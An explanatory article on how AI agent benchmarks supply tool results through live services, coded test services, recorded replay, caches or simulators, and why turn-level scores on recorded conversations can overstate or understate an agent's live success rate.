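# Simulated and Replayed Tool Results in AI Agent Benchmarks

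## How agents use tools and how benchmarks supply the results

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling other software, known as tools. It might look up an order, read the result, and then decide whether to issue a refund. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Unlike a list of exam questions, a benchmark for tool-using agents has to return a result whenever the agent calls a tool. Some benchmarks pass the call on to a real service. Many instead return a result from an old recording or have a second language model write one that looks plausible.

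How a benchmark supplies tool results matters because the agent acts on them. An invented or out-of-date result can lead the agent to take steps it would not have taken with the real service, and a recorded result can hide a mistake that the real service would have exposed.

### The agent loop

A language model produces text, so it needs a second program to act on the world. Anthropic's developer guide, *How tool use works*, says, "The model never runs anything on its own."

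The loop starts when the program sends the model the user's request and a list of functions, each with a name, a description and the parameters it takes. The model either replies in words or emits a function call (also known as a tool call), a structured request to run one named function with given arguments. The program runs the function and adds the tool result to the conversation. This result may be data, a confirmation or an error. The program then sends the whole conversation back to the model, and the process repeats until the model answers the user instead of making another call. OpenAI's *Function calling* gives a minimal example. A user asks about the weather in Paris, the model calls `get_weather` with Paris as the location, the function returns 25 degrees Celsius, and the model puts that result into a sentence.

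Anthropic notes that the model receives a function's description and its result but never the code behind it. Whoever runs a benchmark can therefore put a real airline's system, a toy database or a text file behind a function named `change_flight`, and the result can have the same format in all three cases.

Many tool results depend on state, the stored data that calls read and change, such as bookings, files and account balances. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) writes the effect of a call as a mapping, (s, a) → (s′, o), in which call a, made in state s, leads to state s′ and returns an observation o, the tool result. A read leaves the state unchanged, while a write changes it, and a later read should reflect that change. The dependence can be less visible. In an example from *TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), an agent tries to text someone while the phone's cellular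 service is off. It gets a connection error and has to work out that it must first call a different function to turn the service on.

Each call therefore helps determine the next result, which in turn shapes the call after it. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, calls this a closed loop through the environment and contrasts it with the open loop that evaluators implicitly assume when they replay old logs.

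### Reference trajectories and call matching

Many benchmarks start from a completed conversation regarded as correct. This reference trajectory contains the tool calls, results and replies in order. It can serve as an answer key and as a source of results to return when the agent calls a tool.

When a reference call serves as the answer key, the scoring program compares the agent's call with it, a process known as call matching. The program first parses the agent's call into an abstract syntax tree, a structure from compiler design that keeps the logical parts of code and drops the punctuation and spacing (*Reasoning through Exploration*, 2025). It then compares the function's name, parameter names and parameter values with those in the reference call. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses this method because it can check the structure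 of a call without running every tool, which lets it scale to thousands of functions. A deterministic matcher also avoids the cost and variance of using a language model as a judge, according to *Notation Matters* (2026), a study of data formats that draws on the leaderboard.

Matching an agent's call against a reference call requires deciding which differences count. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) observes that the order of a call's arguments may be irrelevant, whereas a changed account identifier usually means a different request. Free text is harder to compare. In *CONFETTI*, Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues (2025) give text values a graded similarity score and treat everything else as a match or a miss. A miss shows only that the agent did something other than the reference. Matching can't establish whether the agent's call would have worked, because the call was never run.

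A benchmark can also use the reference trajectory as the agent's history. Alkhouli and colleagues cut each conversation just before a function call, give the model everything up to that point, and score what it calls next. This evaluation is off-policy, meaning that someone or something other than the tested agent produced the histories. In an on-policy evaluation, the agent produces them itself. The terms come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule an agent follows in choosing its next action. Lu and colleagues object that a benchmark built on predefined conversations cannot measure how an agent performs under its own policy. An on-policy evaluation can still use simulated tools, such as a service simulated by another language model.

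### Five ways to supply a result

The most direct way to supply a result is live execution, in which the program sends the call to the real service. The result depends on the service's state at that moment, which other people may also be changing. Writes change the service's real data, so later reads by the agent or anyone else reflect the change.

A coded test service is a program that imitates the real one, keeps its own state and executes the agent's calls. Yao and colleagues built an airline this way, with 300 flights and 2,000 reservations in a database that only function calls can read or alter. Each function is deterministic Python code, so its result depends only on the stored state and the arguments, and a write changes later reads as it would in a live system. The weak point is fidelity, or how closely the substitute's results and state changes match those of the real service. The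 airline's functions reject a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, but they don't block changes to basic economy flights, which the airline's rules forbid and a real booking system might well refuse. The agent has to apply that rule itself.

In recorded lookup, the benchmark returns a result stored from an earlier conversation or run instead of executing the call. A write has no effect on later reads, because there is normally no state for it to change. In CONFETTI, for example, the functions have no implementation. Human authors played both the customer and the agent, and whenever they entered a function call, an internal model generated the return value. That value became a fixed part of the conversation used to test agents.

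A test that replays recorded results also needs a rule for matching each call to a stored result. Song (2026) compares two such rules in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, a proposal for testing agents inside companies. The first returns results in their original order, so an agent that swaps two harmless reads, such as `get_policy` and `get_submission`, receives the wrong result for each. Song prefers the second, which matches on the call's arguments and a simulated session state. This removes the dependence on order and brings the replay somewhat closer to a coded test service. Song warns that recorded results still stop being valid once the agent takes an unrecorded path.

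A response cache stores results from many runs, indexed by function name and arguments. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) adds two fallbacks for calls that the cache lacks. For these calls, the server first tries the real service, and if that fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response from the function's documentation and up to five stored examples. Whatever comes back goes into the cache, so the next identical call gets an identical answer. This consistency is the purpose of the design, but it is a weakness when calls can change state. The index covers only the category, tool, function name and arguments, so if an agent reads some data, changes it and repeats the read, it gets the old result.

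The remaining option is to let a language model write every result. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives such a simulator the rules of the environment, the list of functions, a starting state, and notes on what each part of the state means. After that, the state is kept only in the conversation. One note is that remaining inventory decreases after each booking. No database enforces this, so a later read will reflect an earlier write only as long as the model follows the note.

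Simulated tools differ from simulated users. In τ-bench, a language model simulates the customer, while ordinary code returns the results of function calls.

### A flight change under each method

Suppose a customer, Maya Lindgren, wants to move her flight from Tuesday to Thursday. In the recorded conversation, an earlier agent made three calls to search for her by name, read her reservation and change the flight. The agent under test searches by email instead, which is reasonable. The retail policy in τ-bench, for example, lets an agent find a customer by email or by name and zip code. The agent then reads the reservation and describes the change to Maya. It waits for her to confirm, as the airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025) requires, and calls `change_flight`. It then reads the reservation again to check the change.

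| Method | What the search by email returns | What the second reading returns |
|---|---|---|
| Live execution | Maya's record as the airline holds it today | Thursday, and a real seat has changed hands |
| Coded test service | Maya's record from the test database | Thursday |
| Recorded lookup, in order | The stored result of the search by name | Nothing, since the recording ended with the change |
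| Recorded lookup, by arguments | An error, since no stored call matches | Tuesday, from the only stored reading |
| Response cache with fallback | A stored answer if an earlier run made this exact call; otherwise the live service's answer, or failing that a model's | Tuesday, stored at the first reading |
| Simulator | A record that the model writes, drawn from the starting state if Maya is in it | Thursday, if the model has kept track |

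Replaying the recording in order gives the agent Maya's record whatever email address it enters. Had the agent mistyped the address, a live airline system would have returned an error or perhaps a stranger's details, but the recording would still have returned Maya's record. Looking up recorded results by their arguments has the opposite problem, because a sensible call can return an error. The agent may recover by trying her name, but that takes an extra step that a live run would not have needed.

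In a benchmark like CONFETTI, the agent would get no result for its search. The matcher would match the function name but not the parameter, and the history for the next call would show a search by name instead of the search the agent made.

With the cache, the trouble arrives late. The first reading of the reservation went into the store, the second reading has the same function name and the same arguments, and so it returns Tuesday. An agent that checks its work could reasonably conclude that the change had failed and try again. (The cache does not rule out real consequences either. If no earlier run had stored this particular `change_flight` call, the rules of Guo and colleagues would send it to the live service.)

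The simulator's answer depends on how much detail the task's author included in the starting state. If the state includes Maya and her email address, the simulator has the information it needs. If it includes only her name, the simulator must either report that no such customer exists or make up the missing details. An invented customer number or reservation would then carry over into every later call, and the format of the result would not show that it was invented.

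### Reasons for avoiding live execution

Live execution is realistic, but the flight example shows why benchmark developers shy away from it. Every run would change a real booking and charge a real card, and one run would not be enough. To check their 115 retail tasks for ambiguity, Yao and colleagues ran each one more than 40 times, for a total of over 4,600 conversations. Against a real shop, these would have left many returns and cancellations for someone to undo. Even harmless calls take time and money, and Song considers live testing after every change to an agent's code too slow and expensive to be practical.

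Benchmark builders often have no access to the real systems. Hu and colleagues wanted to test agents on jobs such as emergency-room triage, customs processing and nuclear reactor monitoring. Most of the systems used for such work have no public interface, and mistakes in them can be irreversible.

Live results are also unstable. When Guo and colleagues tried to reproduce experiments from ToolBench, an earlier benchmark that relied on a large collection of online services, many calls failed because services had expired, the network had faults or authentication no longer worked. Even when a service works, its answers change, so if two agents take a live test a month apart, some of the gap between their scores may come from those changes. *Notation Matters* leaves the leaderboard's live categories out of its experiments for this reason. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026)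 proposes replaying old investigations of system faults in three modes. The first is a read-only walkthrough that executes nothing, the second gives a new model the recorded results, and the third re-runs the original plan against live systems and gets different results because conditions have changed. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) keeps both live and replayed runs where it can, using live execution for realism and replay for controlled comparisons.

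## Why a score on recorded steps can differ from success in a live run

In a live run, an agent works from the results of its own earlier calls. When a benchmark scores recorded steps, the scoring program returns the agent to the reference trajectory before every step, whatever the agent did in the previous one. The score can therefore be higher or lower than the agent's success rate in a live run, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

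### Closed and open loops

Let hₖ stand for the history before step k, meaning the user's request and every call and result so far. The agent reads hₖ and chooses a call aₖ. In a live run the service executes that call, its stored state moves from sₖ to sₖ₊₁, and it returns a result oₖ₊₁. The next history is then

hₖ₊₁ = (hₖ, aₖ, oₖ₊₁).

This is a closed loop, because the agent's output at step k comes back as part of its input at step k+1. In a replayed run the next history is

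ĥₖ₊₁ = (ĥₖ, âₖ, ôₖ₊₁),

where the hats mark recorded calls and results. The agent's own call aₖ appears nowhere in it. The scoring program marks that call right or wrong and throws it away, so the loop is open.

In a closed loop, a call can affect the next step in two ways. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes both for robots that learn from human demonstrations. An action can change the world, and so change what the robot sees next. It can also affect the next decision directly, if the robot takes its own last action as an input. The paper's example of this direct effect is a self-driving car. In human driving data, braking now strongly predicts braking a moment later, so the car learns to repeat its last action, and after braking once by mistake it keeps braking.

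A language-model agent's mistake can affect its later steps through the data its tools read or through the conversation. If an agent moves Maya Lindgren, the airline customer in the earlier example, to the wrong flight, later lookups of her reservation will show that flight. If it sends a call with a misspelled parameter, the airline's data don't change, but the bad call stays in the conversation, where the model may copy it. Replay prevents both kinds of mistake from affecting later steps.

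Network engineers often compare methods of choosing video quality during streaming by replaying recorded network speeds. Replay is valid when the change being tested does not affect the recording, a condition that *CausalSim* (2022) calls the exogenous trace assumption. An agent's tool results violate this assumption whenever a different call would have returned a different result.

### What a turn-level score estimates

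Turn-level evaluation is the name for scoring recorded steps one at a time, and teacher forcing means replacing the model's own earlier steps with the reference steps. If A is the turn-level score and S the live success rate, then

A = the share of steps where aₖ matches âₖ, over histories from the reference trajectories;

S = the share of tasks completed, over runs that the agent itself produces.

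A counts matched calls and S counts finished tasks, and they average over different histories. The same problem arises in imitation learning, which trains systems to copy an expert's recorded behaviour. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, distinguish the mix of situations that the expert meets from the mix that the learner meets when it acts for itself. A turn-level score measures the agent's accuracy in the expert's situations. Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents*, reach the same conclusion from tests of customer-support agents. In their account, a good score means that a model tends to choose the right next step when given a correct history, but the score does not test the separate ability to produce such a history through its own decisions.

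### Why the score can be too high

Under teacher forcing, a mistake affects the score for only one step. If an agent opens the wrong customer's record at step 2, it loses a mark but starts step 3 with the right record. In a live run, it would start step 3 with the wrong record, and the mistake could spoil every step that follows.

Laskar and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models on synthetic support conversations and tested them both with the reference history and with the models' own earlier outputs. The best model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded on 54.6% of steps with the reference history. When it had to continue from its own outputs, it completed 8 of the 77 workflows that needed tools, and a language-model judge accepted none of the eight as a full success. Errors carried forward from earlier steps probably explain only part of this difference. The continued runs still required exact copies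 of the reference calls and kept the user's turns fixed, so some workable routes may also have counted as failures.

The reference calls in a correct history also serve as worked examples, from which the model can pick up the right function names, argument formats and order of work. Alkhouli and colleagues suspected this effect when the largest Llama model in their tests seemed to do better in longer conversations, where a live agent would have had more chances to make mistakes.

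In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how errors in the history affect a model's later answers. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, then gave them one word per turn and asked for the running total. They rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if it added the new number properly to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. The models made more new errors as the share of errors in the history rose. Even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which were nearly perfect with a clean history, got worse with a faulty one. The exception was Qwen3 models that reason before answering, whose accuracy held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong.

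For agents that reason in this way, a clean history may therefore help less. But errors that change the service's state, such as cancelling the wrong booking, remain even if the model's own past text has little influence on its later steps.

In *When History Lies*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) planted misleading traces in the histories of tool-using agents. In one example, a failed call used the parameter name `paymentId` where the tool expects `payment_id`. The failure changed nothing in the airline reservation, so the right next call is the same with or without it. Across the benchmark, such traces caused the small model Qwen3-1.7B to get wrong 32.1% of the decisions it had made correctly with the original history. The much larger Qwen3-32B fell from 71.7% to 65.9% on a measure that gives equal weight to making the right call and to making no call when none is needed. Because another model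 wrote the traces, the experiment shows how far a bad history can mislead an agent, but not how often agents create such histories themselves.

### Why the score can be too low

When each step is matched against a single reference, an agent loses marks for taking a different action that is also correct. Maya's agent, which searched by email instead of by name, loses a mark on a step that would have worked. An agent that never makes a mistake but takes an equally good alternative at three steps in every ten would score 70% on the benchmark, even though it would complete every task in a live run.

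A score on recorded steps also gives no credit for recovering from the agent's own errors. In a live run, an agent that gets an error message can read it, fix the argument and try again. Under teacher forcing, the agent never sees the result of its own bad call, so it can't fix it. A reference trajectory may include an error and its repair, but that error was made in the recorded run and appears only at the step where it was recorded.

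A history that someone else wrote can also put a model at a disadvantage. In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) test models that operate phone apps from screenshots. They observe that a reconstructed history may leave out the model's own reasoning from earlier steps. Their semi-online evaluation keeps the model's own action and reasoning in the history wherever the action matched the reference, and uses the reference everywhere else. Scores rose across the model families they tested. The new scores also tracked success on AndroidWorld, an interactive phone benchmark, more closely than ordinary turn-level scores, though this comparison covered only six models. The method still returns the agent to the reference path after every mismatch.

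### Ten steps at 90% accuracy

A small calculation shows how much recovery matters. Suppose a task takes ten steps, an agent that is on course makes a correct call 90% of the time, and the matcher accepts every correct call. The benchmark puts the agent on course before every step, so the agent's turn-level score is 90%.

If no error can be repaired, the agent has to get all ten steps right. Since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, it succeeds in about 35% of live runs.

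Now let half of the derailed runs return to course at each step. Every run is either on course or derailed, which makes this a two-state chain. If cₖ is the share of runs on course after k steps, then

cₖ₊₁ = 0.9cₖ + 0.5(1 − cₖ), starting from c₀ = 1.

The share of runs on course after k steps is cₖ = 5/6 + (1/6) × 0.4ᵏ. The last term shrinks quickly, so after ten steps about 83% of runs are on course. The turn-level score is still 90%, because the agent starts every step of the benchmark on course.

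| Chance that a derailed run recovers at each step | Turn-level score | On course after 10 steps | On course after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 10% | 90% | 55% | 51% |
| 50% | 90% | 83% | 83% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The score and the live result agree only when the recovery rate is 90%, because at that rate a mistake doesn't affect the agent's chances at the next step. The score can also rank agents in the wrong order. An agent with 85% accuracy and a 50% recovery rate would end on course in 77% of runs, while one with 90% accuracy and no ability to recover would do so in 35%.

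Sinha and colleagues use the no-recovery formula, pᵗ for t steps at accuracy p, to show how sensitive success on long tasks is to small improvements in accuracy. At 90% accuracy, success falls below one half at the seventh step; at 99%, it falls below one half at the 69th. They state that the formula assumes steps are independent, accuracy stays constant, and the model never corrects itself. But in their experiment, accuracy fell as a run went on. The success rate also depends on how accuracy varies between tasks. An agent with 100% accuracy on half of the tasks and 80% on the other half still averages 90%, but without recovery it would complete about 55% of ten-step tasks instead of 35%.

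### Errors that grow with the square of the horizon

The best-known theoretical result on this problem comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. They showed that when a system learns from an expert's recorded decisions and then acts alone, the bound on its extra cost grows with the square of the task's length. Ross and colleagues restate the result as follows. Let T be the number of steps, also called the horizon. Let ε be the learner's rate of disagreement with the expert, averaged over situations that the expert meets, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then

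learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε.

The chance that the learner has left the expert's path by any given step is at most Tε, the sum of its error rates over all T steps. Once off the path, it may incur the full cost of 1 at every step, so the extra cost is at most Tε per step and T²ε over all T steps. This argument doesn't depend on how the learner acquired its policy, so it also applies to a language-model agent, with ε equal to one minus the turn-level score. If the matcher wrongly rejects valid alternatives, ε is too large and the bound is looser than necessary.

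Extra cost can really grow this fast. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen (2006) that closely resembles teacher forcing. A predictor has error rate ε when it receives the correct previous output, and then has to run on its own outputs. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 + 1/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹]/(4ε).

With a 1% error rate, a 100-step run would have about 29 mistakes, although multiplying the error rate by the number of steps gives only one.

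The quadratic bound is a worst case, and the extra cost is lower in tasks that allow recovery. Ross and colleagues also prove a bound of uTε on the extra cost, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. However, ε in this bound is the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, which a turn-level benchmark doesn't measure.

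Spencer and colleagues give a bound, TCuε, based on error measured in the expert's situations. C is a cap on how many times more often the learner meets any situation than the expert does. If the recordings cover everything the agent is likely to run into, C is modest and a good turn-level score is some evidence of success in a live run. If the agent can reach a situation that the expert never meets, C is infinite and only the quadratic bound applies.

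How fast the bound grows with the number of steps also depends on how the run is scored. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the standard bound in terms of R × T × ε, where R is the range of the total reward for a whole run. If every step can add or subtract reward, R grows with T and the bound is quadratic in T. But many agent benchmarks record only success or failure at the end, so R is 1 and the agent's failure rate can exceed the expert's by at most Tε. For ten steps at a 1% error rate, this gives 10%, close to the 9.6% failure rate from the no-recovery formula. At a 10% error rate it gives 100%, which is uninformative. The quadratic bound still matters when each step off course does more damage, as when an agent keeps changing the wrong customer's bookings.

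Foster and colleagues also show that a suitable training method can avoid quadratic growth under certain conditions. This result is useful for training imitators, but it doesn't provide a way to convert a turn-level score into a live success rate.

### Correcting the score by importance sampling

It is sometimes possible to estimate one agent's live success rate from runs that another agent produced. The standard method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded runs that the tested agent would have been likely to produce. Let β be the policy behind the recordings and π the policy of the tested agent. If recorded run i had outcome Rᵢ, then over n runs

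estimated success = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ, where wᵢ = ∏ₖ π(aₖ | hₖ) / β(aₖ | hₖ).

Here π(aₖ | hₖ) is the probability that the tested agent would make the recorded call, given the recorded history. Suppose the recorded agent searched for customers by email 20% of the time and by name otherwise, while the tested agent searches by email 80% of the time. A recorded run gets a factor of 4 for that step if it used an email search and a factor of one quarter if it used a name search. Both agents face the same airline system, so its behaviour cancels out of the ratio and the calculation doesn't need a model of it.

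The estimate is correct on average only if β gives some probability to every call that π might make (the coverage condition). If the recorded agent never searched by email, reweighting cannot recover what such a search would have returned.

Long runs make the estimate unreliable even when coverage holds. Suppose the recorded agent chose at random between two calls at every step, while the tested agent always makes the same choice. After ten steps, about one recorded run in 1,024 matches the tested agent's choices. That run gets a weight of 1,024, and the others get zero. After 50 steps, only about one run in 10¹⁵ matches. The estimate is still correct on average, but any realistic set of recordings will contain no matching run, so the estimated success rate will be zero.

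*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) proves that, over runs of T steps, squared error can grow as fast as 2ᵀ even with per-decision importance sampling, which weights each step's reward only by the ratios up to that step. The paper also shows that this growth is avoided if the two policies differ only in one three-step subroutine that each run uses once, because all the other ratios equal 1 and the effective horizon is three steps. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that the per-decision version doesn't always reduce variance in runs of finite length. It makes no difference for an agent whose only reward comes at the end, since that reward is still weighted by the full product of ratios.

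Coverage is hard to achieve with free text because a language model can write any string as its next action. Gonuguntla notes that the recorded model will give almost no probability to most of what another model would write. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, measured this mismatch on four text-based tasks, including online shopping and household chores, and found likelihood ratios spanning roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Even with the recorded agent's probabilities, which evaluators often lack, importance sampling produced rankings that correlated negatively with real performance, at −0.61 on average. Their own method, which trains a simulator on the recorded runs, averaged 0.82. This result is encouraging, but the evidence is thin because five of the six comparisons ranked only five versions of a single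 model, which differed in how often they acted at random.

Turn-level benchmarks usually can't apply this correction, because people wrote many of the reference trajectories, the probabilities of their choices are unknown, and a task often has only one trajectory.

### When replay is sound

In a single-step task, the agent's choice can't affect any later steps. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* that replay can give unbiased results in this setting. A news site shows each visitor a random article and logs whether the visitor clicks. To test a new recommendation method, the evaluator goes through the log and keeps only the visits where the method picks the article that the site showed. With K articles, that is about one visit in K. The proof assumes that visitors are independent and come from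 a stable population, and that the logged articles were chosen at random.

Li and colleagues discard a choice that differs from the recorded one, whereas a call matcher marks it wrong. For a single-step test of function calling to be fair, it therefore also needs a scorer that accepts every correct call.

Replay can also work for longer tasks if every call is a read and only one route is valid. Reads don't change the state, so a recorded result stays correct until the underlying data change. If any detour from the single valid route counts as a failure, a successful agent's history must be identical to the reference. The live success rate on a task is then the product of the agent's accuracies at each step, measured with the correct history. Alkhouli and colleagues score chains of calls with a product of this kind. A plain average of the step accuracies would still overstate success.

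Replay also suits tests of a single component, provided that the component can't influence the recorded material. For example, an airline could use replay to compare how well two models write the closing message to a customer, after all the function calls are done. The calls and results would be the same whichever model wrote the message, so the exogenous trace assumption holds. An evaluator can also use a recorded history to check whether a model extracts the right travel date from a customer's request. This fairly measures that skill at that point in the conversation, but it doesn't measure how often the model would get the customer onto the right flight.

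## Benchmarks that score each turn against a recorded conversation

CONFETTI, the Amazon benchmark from the earlier examples, relies almost entirely on turn-level evaluation. It has 109 conversations and 86 APIs (an API is a set of functions that one program offers to others). Unlike CONFETTI, some related benchmarks run the model's call, but they then return to the recorded conversation.

### How CONFETTI turns conversations into test items

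Alkhouli and colleagues wanted the conversations to be as untidy as real ones, so they gave each author a scenario, a set of APIs and usually a complication. In 11 conversations the user leaves out something the call needs, in seven the user corrects the goal partway through, and in five a call has to fail. When an author entered a call, the annotation software checked it against the function's definition. The author then chose success or an error, and the internal model wrote a matching result.

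Suppose a manager asks how many days of holiday an employee has left. The recorded agent looks up the employee's ID and then requests the balance. This exchange gives two test items. The first contains only the manager's question, and the correct output is the ID lookup. The second adds the recorded lookup and the ID it returned, and the correct output is the balance request. Each item also includes descriptions of the 3 to 25 available functions. Splitting all the conversations this way produces 506 items.

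Every item comes from a point where the recorded agent made a function call, so making a call is always right, and a model that calls functions too often isn't penalized. Alkhouli and colleagues test for this with a separate set of 663 agent turns. A language model labels each reply as a function call, a question to the user, information, a refusal or another kind of reply, and a program compares that label with the human one. The tested models often made calls where the recorded agent had asked or told the user something, and Llama 3.1 70B did so especially often.

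CONFETTI computes its graded score for text values with AlignScore, a model that rates how consistent one passage is with another, so a meeting called "Budget review" can earn credit when the recorded title is "Review of the budget". AlignScore also scores identifiers stored as text, even though an identifier that is almost right is still wrong.

When a request needs several calls in a row, the score for the chain is a product:

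score(ã₁, …, ã_J | c) = ∏ⱼ score(ãⱼ | a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁, c).

Here c is the conversation so far, ãⱼ is the model's call at step j, and a₁ to aⱼ₋₁ are the recorded calls before it, supplied with their results. If the model looks up the wrong employee, it scores 0 on that step. It still receives the correct ID and may score 1 on the balance request, but the chain scores 0.

### Scores and the supplied history

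The published scores are now mainly of historical interest, since the models date from 2024. Amazon's Nova Pro came first by either of its reported scores, 40.91% in the results table and 40.01% in the abstract. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed with 35.46%, then Nova Micro with 33.97% and Llama 3.1 405B with 33.19%. Claude 3 Haiku came last with 18.30%. Alkhouli and colleagues argue that human-written conversations avoid favouring any family of models. But Amazon's internal model wrote the tool results, though nothing in the paper shows that this helped Nova Pro.

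Chains were much harder. On chains of two calls, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.46% and Nova Pro 17.29%. On chains of three or more calls, Nova Pro did best with 17.71%, but there were only 47 of these, so a single chain could move that score by two points.

Alkhouli and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini check whether models had invented parameter values. It accepted 72.4% of the values from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most of any model. But it accepted only 83.1% of the values in the human-written reference calls, so for about one value in six, either the judge or the reference was wrong.

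Alkhouli and colleagues note that their benchmark differs from real use in that the model continues from a history it didn't produce and its calls aren't executed. They suspect that the supplied history explains why Llama 3.1 405B scores better in longer conversations, but they didn't test this by giving the model its own earlier calls instead. The group with the longest histories had only 25 examples, and its requests may just have been easier.

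### Why the user's side is recorded too

Alkhouli and colleagues considered two alternatives to scoring each turn separately. A language model could play the user and respond to whatever the agent does, but the simulated user's mistakes would obscure the agent's performance. The benchmark could also fix the user's messages in advance and let the agent run, but this penalises any agent that leaves the expected path. Scoring each turn separately isolates the model's behaviour at that turn and allows a direct comparison with a reference call.

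The worry about simulated users has some support. Lu and colleagues built a benchmark with a simulated user and had people check 1,032 conversations for the simulated user's errors. When GPT-4o played the user and was given only a goal, it invented information in 12.4% of conversations and failed to follow its instructions in 6.2%. Better prompts reduced the combined error rate to about 8%. This rate varied little between agents, from 7.8% with Claude 3 Opus to 8.1% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Errors spread this evenly add noise to every agent's score but are unlikely to change which agent scores higher, so they are a weaker reason to avoid simulated users when the aim is to compare agents.

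### What API-Bank, ToolTalk and HammerBench execute

*API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tests models on 314 dialogues containing 753 API calls. Its developers spent 98 person-days writing working code for 73 APIs. Functions that need a database can read and change a real one, which is filled with initial entries. Search functions work more like lookups of recorded results. The developers collected every query in the test dialogues, saved the results at one point in time and wrote them into the code so that searches would return the same results in later runs.

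API-Bank runs each call and scores its effect rather than its wording. A call is correct if it makes the same database queries or changes as the reference call and returns the same result. The conversation history is still recorded, however. The standard prompt asks for a request "based on the previous dialogue context". An adaptation of the benchmark for an open-source agent framework, CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.benchmarks.apibank*, loads a stored history for each test and asks for a single call. In a copy of the code on Hugging Face, the program writes the recorded calls and their outputs into that history. The 50 dialogues that test planning may work differently, since their prompt tells the model that it will receive the result of each call before making the next.

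*ToolTalk* (Farn and Shin, 2023) contains 78 conversations that use 28 tools for jobs such as sending email and setting alarms. Each tool has a Python implementation and invented data behind it. After each user message, the model can make any number of calls before it replies, and the tools execute each call and return a result. The test program then replaces the model's calls and reply with the recorded ones before moving on to the next user message, so the run is on-policy only within a turn.

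This arrangement lets a model recover from an error if it does so before replying. In one experiment, Farn and Shin removed the tools' documentation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to send badly formatted arguments, receive an error, repeat the same format and eventually give up. GPT-4's success rate on the harder conversations fell from 50% to 34%. A benchmark that never runs the call would have marked the first bad argument wrong without showing what the model did next.

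ToolTalk's scoring also depends on what a call does. For searches, the scorer compares the results and ignores the arguments. One tool finds users by username or email address, so a model gets credit for using either if the search returns the same person. Maya Lindgren's agent, which searched by email where the recorded agent had used her name, would lose no marks under a rule like this. For calls that change something, the scorer compares the arguments. A conversation counts as a success if the model made every reference call and no wrong changes, even if it also made extra searches.

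Returning to the recorded conversation after each turn hides some of the effects of an agent's mistakes. Farn and Shin found that models often acted before the user had supplied the necessary details, and made up plausible values to fill the gaps. These premature calls accounted for 32% of GPT-4's failing turns. The conversation counts as a failure, but the next user message arrives as though the agent had asked for the missing details. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether the model would have noticed and undone its mistake, for example by deleting an unwanted calendar event.

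*HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tests phone assistants on fixed synthetic dialogues and describes no execution of calls. At every turn, the model has to write a function call with the information it has so far, leaving unknown parameters blank, which the paper calls a snapshot. The paper reports the share of correct calls and two measures for whole conversations. The progress rate is the share of a conversation's turns that the model gets right before its first error, so a first error at the third of five turns gives 40%. The success rate is the share of conversations with no errors. On dialogues where the assistant asks for one detail at a time, GPT-4o got 72.5% of calls right, but its progress rate was 66.0% and its success rate was 55.0%.

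The supplied dialogue can also mislead the model. In one example, the recorded assistant asks for a passenger's name and ID number, and the user gives only the name, Bob. The tested model then fills in the ID as 123456789. Wang and colleagues attribute the error to the question about the ID, which the tested model hadn't asked. ToolACE-8B, a small model trained for function calling, had a progress rate of 42.6% when the assistant asked for one detail at a time and 25.9% when it asked for several and the user answered one, while GPT-4o's rate didn't fall.

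| Benchmark | What happens to the model's call | History for the next scored step | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONFETTI | The scorer compares it with the recorded call | Recorded calls and results | The same function and parameters, with graded credit for text |
| API-Bank | A coded test service runs it | Recorded calls and results, except perhaps in planning tests | The same database effect and result |
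| ToolTalk | A coded test service runs it and the model sees the result | The model's own calls until it replies, then the recorded ones | Every reference call and no wrong changes |
| HammerBench | The scorer compares it with the reference call | The recorded dialogue | A matching call at each turn |

### The objection to predefined dialogues

Lu and colleagues object that predefined conversations can't test an agent's own policy, and they name API-Bank and ToolTalk. The objection is a little too strong for ToolTalk, because within a turn the agent does act on the results of its own calls, but it holds fully once the user speaks again. It applies at least as well to CONFETTI, which came later, and to HammerBench. Wang and colleagues concede that their fixed dialogues cover fewer paths than conversations generated during the test, and that they don't measure a model's ability to explore.

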